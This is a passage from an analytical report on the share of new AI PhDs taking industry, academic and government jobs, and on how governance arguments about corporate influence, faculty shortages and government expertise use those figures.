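It is also unclear whether the 2025 rebound came from companies hiring more or universities hiring less. In the fixed group of departments used to count doctorates, computer science PhDs rose by 16% in 2025. If departments knew the outcomes of the same proportion of graduates as before, the shares imply that roughly 30% more graduates took company jobs and slightly fewer took academic ones. The full set of respondents points mainly to a fall in academic jobs, with 7% more graduates in companies and 27% fewer in academia, but 16 fewer departments replied. The fixed group is the better guide, although it overrepresents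 large departments.

The number of new AI PhDs will keep affecting industry's share, whatever employers do. The Computing Research Association reports that new computer science doctoral enrolments fell by 15% in 2025, and it expects fewer PhDs in the early 2030s as a result. Between 2022 and 2024, industry's share fell because the number of new AI PhDs grew while the number taking company jobs held steady. If the number of new AI PhDs falls and companies keep hiring about 290 a year, industry's share will rise again.

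## What governance arguments take from the figure

Policy writers mostly cite the industry share to support other arguments. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson compared the share in 2004 and 2020 to argue that companies are gaining control over the direction of AI and that governments should fund alternatives. Other writers use the same numbers to argue that universities are losing teachers and independent researchers. Another argument is based on the very small share of new PhDs who go into government.

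### Companies and the direction of AI

The argument in the 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson has five steps:

1. Companies hire most new AI PhDs, and they also have the most computing power and the largest datasets.
2. These resources produce the leading results. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and nearly all of them by 2021.
3. In AI, the models that companies turn into products are often the ones that advance basic research, so a lead in applied work also brings influence over basic research. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and companies put it to use almost at once.
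4. Companies favour profitable topics, so they may leave public needs unmet, much as drug companies have neglected the needs of poorer countries.
5. Outside auditors can't fully correct for this unless they have access to companies' systems or the resources to build competing ones.

The three researchers conclude that governments should pay for computing power, public datasets and university posts that keep top researchers. They cite the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US plan for shared computing and data, as an example. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in 2024, and senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in April 2026 to make it permanent, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*.

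Later papers repeat parts of this argument. *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence* (2025) cites the 70.7% figure as evidence of industry dominance, alongside computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's appeal for public funding so that academics can still afford AI research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites the 70% figure and blames the brain drain for an "over-representation of companies" at major AI conferences.

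Whether companies are over-represented depends on the comparison. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The study counted every job outside universities, including those in hospitals, as industry. By 2019, 68% of these researchers worked in industry, but industry's share of AI papers was only about 32%, which is rather little relative to its headcount.

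A bigger problem is that the share covers every company, so it can't show that a few are in charge, and the survey doesn't publish employers' names. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, come closer to testing this. They matched authors from 89 computer science conferences to online professional profiles, covering about 150,000 careers worldwide, and checked where PhD graduates worked three years after finishing. The six firms in the table are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft.

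| PhD class | Any company | One of the six firms | Tenure-track post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% | 5% | 26% |
| 2020 | 53% | 11% | 15% |

About four fifths of the 2020 graduates in industry worked for companies other than the six firms, but the six firms' share doubled, and they account for about 6 of the 14 percentage points by which industry's share grew. The table covers all of computing, and AI researchers are probably more likely to join the big firms. Each extra AI paper before the PhD was associated with a 0.7-point higher chance of starting at one of the six. The six include IBM but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so their share doesn't measure concentration among frontier AI developers.

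The big firms also seem to seek out AI researchers, rather than just hiring those who already prefer industry. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, publishes its rejected submissions and referees' scores. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted between 2017 and 2020. They weighted the rejected authors to match the accepted ones, on average, on referee scores, age, education and job history. Among authors not already at one of the six firms, acceptance raised the chance of moving to one by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. The true effect could be smaller if the two groups differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe, such as ambition.

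Akcigit and colleagues also found a shift towards "incumbents", meaning firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. After 2017, the yearly rate at which AI academics under 40 left for incumbents rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other employers stayed at 2.6%. Some of the rise may come from the definition, because Google reached the 20-year threshold in 2018. Meta, founded in 2004, was probably still too young to count when the data ended in 2021.

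Counts of models are more direct evidence of who leads in AI development. In 2023, industry produced 51 notable machine learning models, academia 15, and the two together another 21, according to *The New Gravity* (2026). Industry working alone thus produced 59% of that year's models, and its share rose to close to 90% in 2024 and above 90% in 2025, although academia remained the leading source of highly cited AI research. What counts as "notable" is a judgement, and these totals don't show how many companies were involved, but they do measure what companies build. Industry's share of models rose sharply while its share of new AI PhDs was falling, so the PhD share is evidently a poor guide to who builds the leading models.

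#### Does moving to a company change the research?

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, to study AI researchers who move to industry. Young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move, and their later research tended to be less novel and less influential.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, give figures from a model of data on nearly seven million papers. According to the model, researchers about five years into their careers with top-cited work were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This ratio is less informative than it sounds because the two groups differ in both career stage and citations. The veterans' chance of moving also must be at most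 1% a year, or the younger group's would be above 100%.

The drop in novelty and impact is also hard to interpret, because people who get an industry offer just after their best work would probably do less striking work next wherever they went. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) compared academic, industry and mixed teams and found that no type of team led on both novelty and impact.

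The evidence on publishing is stronger. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who left academia with similar ones who moved between universities. Three years after the move, the leavers' paper output had fallen by 64% relative to the other group, and their patents had risen by 530%, from a low base. Miserocchi and colleagues found a 57% fall after five years among people who joined the six big firms, compared with people who took tenure-track jobs. They estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year this way. However, researchers heading for these firms had been publishing more and more before they moved. If they did so to attract an offer, the estimate is too high. Their number of high-impact AI papers rose after they joined, so the loss seems to be mostly in less-cited AI work and in other areas of computing.

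All this gives some support to the worry about companies steering research, but the case for public computing doesn't depend much on where PhDs take jobs. Even if every new AI PhD stayed at a university, they would still lack the hardware to train or study the largest models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson accept something close to this when they write that the aim should be for academia to have enough capability to audit companies' models or build alternatives, rather than to do a particular share of research. The share of PhDs who take industry jobs doesn't measure that capability.

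### Teachers and independent researchers

People who warn of a brain drain start from the same percentage. They argue that because most new AI PhDs join companies, university teaching will suffer, and so will research that no company would pay for. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) covers these fears and cites the rise from 20% to 70%, though it dates the 70% to 2023. US officials have given similar warnings. The Congressional Research Service called companies' hiring of AI faculty "eating the seed corn".

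Governance arguments often treat new graduates and professors who already have university posts as one group. In 2022, 66 of the 8,738 computing faculty in the US and Canada, less than 1%, left for non-academic jobs. That was up from 46 the year before, but total departures also rose, from 303 to 405. These counts cover all of computing, so AI professors may be leaving at a higher rate.

Universities need enough good candidates for the posts they have, not most of each year's graduates. *AI Faculty Shortages*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested three explanations for the lack of AI teaching: companies are taking professors, too few new PhDs want to be professors, or universities have created too few posts. It found the most support for the last.

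Between 2011 and 2020, the number of students in the US computer science departments that answered the Taulbee Survey tripled, from 60,661 to 182,262. The number of faculty grew by only 43%, so the number of students per faculty member rose from about 14 to 29. Departments had filled about 70 to 80% of their open tenure-track posts each year since 2008, which suggests that candidates had not become scarcer. In 2019, AI and related specialties made up 18% of advertised posts and 26% of hires. In a 2020 survey of 398 AI PhD students, 71% were interested in academic research jobs and 90% in industry research jobs.

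This argument has some weaknesses. A faculty search counts as successful when a department hires a professor from another university, even though the total number of professors hasn't changed. Stanford HAI reports that candidates turning down offers explained 55% of unfilled faculty positions in 2022, up from 34% in 2011. Over the same period, the share left unfilled because departments found nobody suitable fell from 37% to 15%. It is unclear whether the candidates who turned down offers chose companies or other universities.

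CSET's data also stop in 2020, before the recent rise in pay. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of AI academics leaving each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. This is well above the rate for computing faculty, but the study counts anyone with a published paper and a university job, not only professors. That includes many PhD students, so a student who graduates and joins Google counts as an academic leaving for industry.

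A steady number of new academics could also hide a change in who stays. Miserocchi and colleagues found that the shift from tenure-track jobs to big technology firms was, if anything, slightly sharper among graduates of top-50 departments. If the strongest candidates are leaving, universities could be worse off even if they fill every post.

#### The pay gap

Higher pay in industry gives the best researchers an obvious reason to leave academia. In 2001, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 a year, compared with $301,000 for the top 1% in academia. By 2021, the figures were about $1.9 million and $392,000, all in 2015 dollars, according to Akcigit and colleagues.

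Later reporting describes even larger offers. Schneier and Sanders mention a reported Meta package of $250 million over four years for a researcher who had co-founded a start-up. New PhDs get much less. A Northwestern professor told Sternlicht that corporate research jobs can pay up to five times a professor's salary, which averages $155,000. A department chair at the University of Chicago described a student who left the PhD program for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. That student won't appear in the industry share, because the survey counts only people who finish their PhDs.

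The professors Sternlicht interviewed disagreed about whether such offers amount to a brain drain. Johns Hopkins, which planned to hire more than 100 tenure-track faculty for a new data science and AI institute, had received hundreds of applications. This fits CSET's view that academia is short of posts, though the evidence comes from a university with $2 billion to spend on the project. The rise after 2022 in the number of new AI PhDs entering academia also fits that view, since computing departments were expanding at the time.

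Losing independent experts is a separate problem from losing teachers, and AI PhDs are only part of it. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) reports that Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors within a few months, all on leave from their universities. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, told her that even the prospect of a company job can narrow what academics study and recommend. Brad Carson, who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic, said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in tech would not let them publish. These are individual accounts, and Carson didn't name the companies. But if Casper is right, some academics are already less independent than their job titles suggest, and a survey of first jobs would still count them as staying in academia.

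### Expertise in government

The argument about government expertise is roughly that officials can't oversee AI without people who understand it in depth, that new AI PhDs are such people, and that only 0.76% of them joined government in 2022, so governments lack the expertise they need.

Governments hired 3 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 9 in 2024. These numbers are too small to show that government expertise tripled in two years, or that there was a crisis in 2022. A percentage is also the wrong measure, because a government office needs a certain number of capable staff however many people graduate that year. If governments had hired 30 AI PhDs from the class of 2024, their share would have been only 6.5%, but those 30 could make a real difference to a small agency.

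Data on first jobs also leave out most of the ways governments get expertise. An agency can hire an engineer with ten years at a technology company, borrow a professor for two years, pay a contractor, or train staff whose degrees are in statistics or security. None of these people would be counted in the 0.76%, and neither would outside advisers. Chad Jones, one of the economists Anthropic hired, also sits on a Federal Reserve task force on AI, as an independent expert according to the company. That gives the government access to expertise, but from someone who works in the industry.

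Governments do seem to have a recruitment problem, though. In a CSET survey of 254 recent AI PhDs from top US programs, 31% said they would consider a government job, compared with 75% for academia and 68% for a large company. Between 64% and 70% rated growth opportunities, professional culture, technical challenges and ownership of their research as extremely important, and respondents found government less attractive on each. The type of work also matters, since about 65% of AI PhD students in the 2020 survey were interested in research jobs at government labs and agencies.

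Citizenship rules narrow the pool further. Most US federal jobs are open only to citizens, and international students made up 65.9% of new computer science PhDs in 2022, by Stanford HAI's count. Even so, far more graduates would consider government work than take it, so part of the problem may be the number and kind of jobs on offer. It would be more useful to know how many technical staff work at the agencies that test AI models, how many posts are vacant, and how long people stay.
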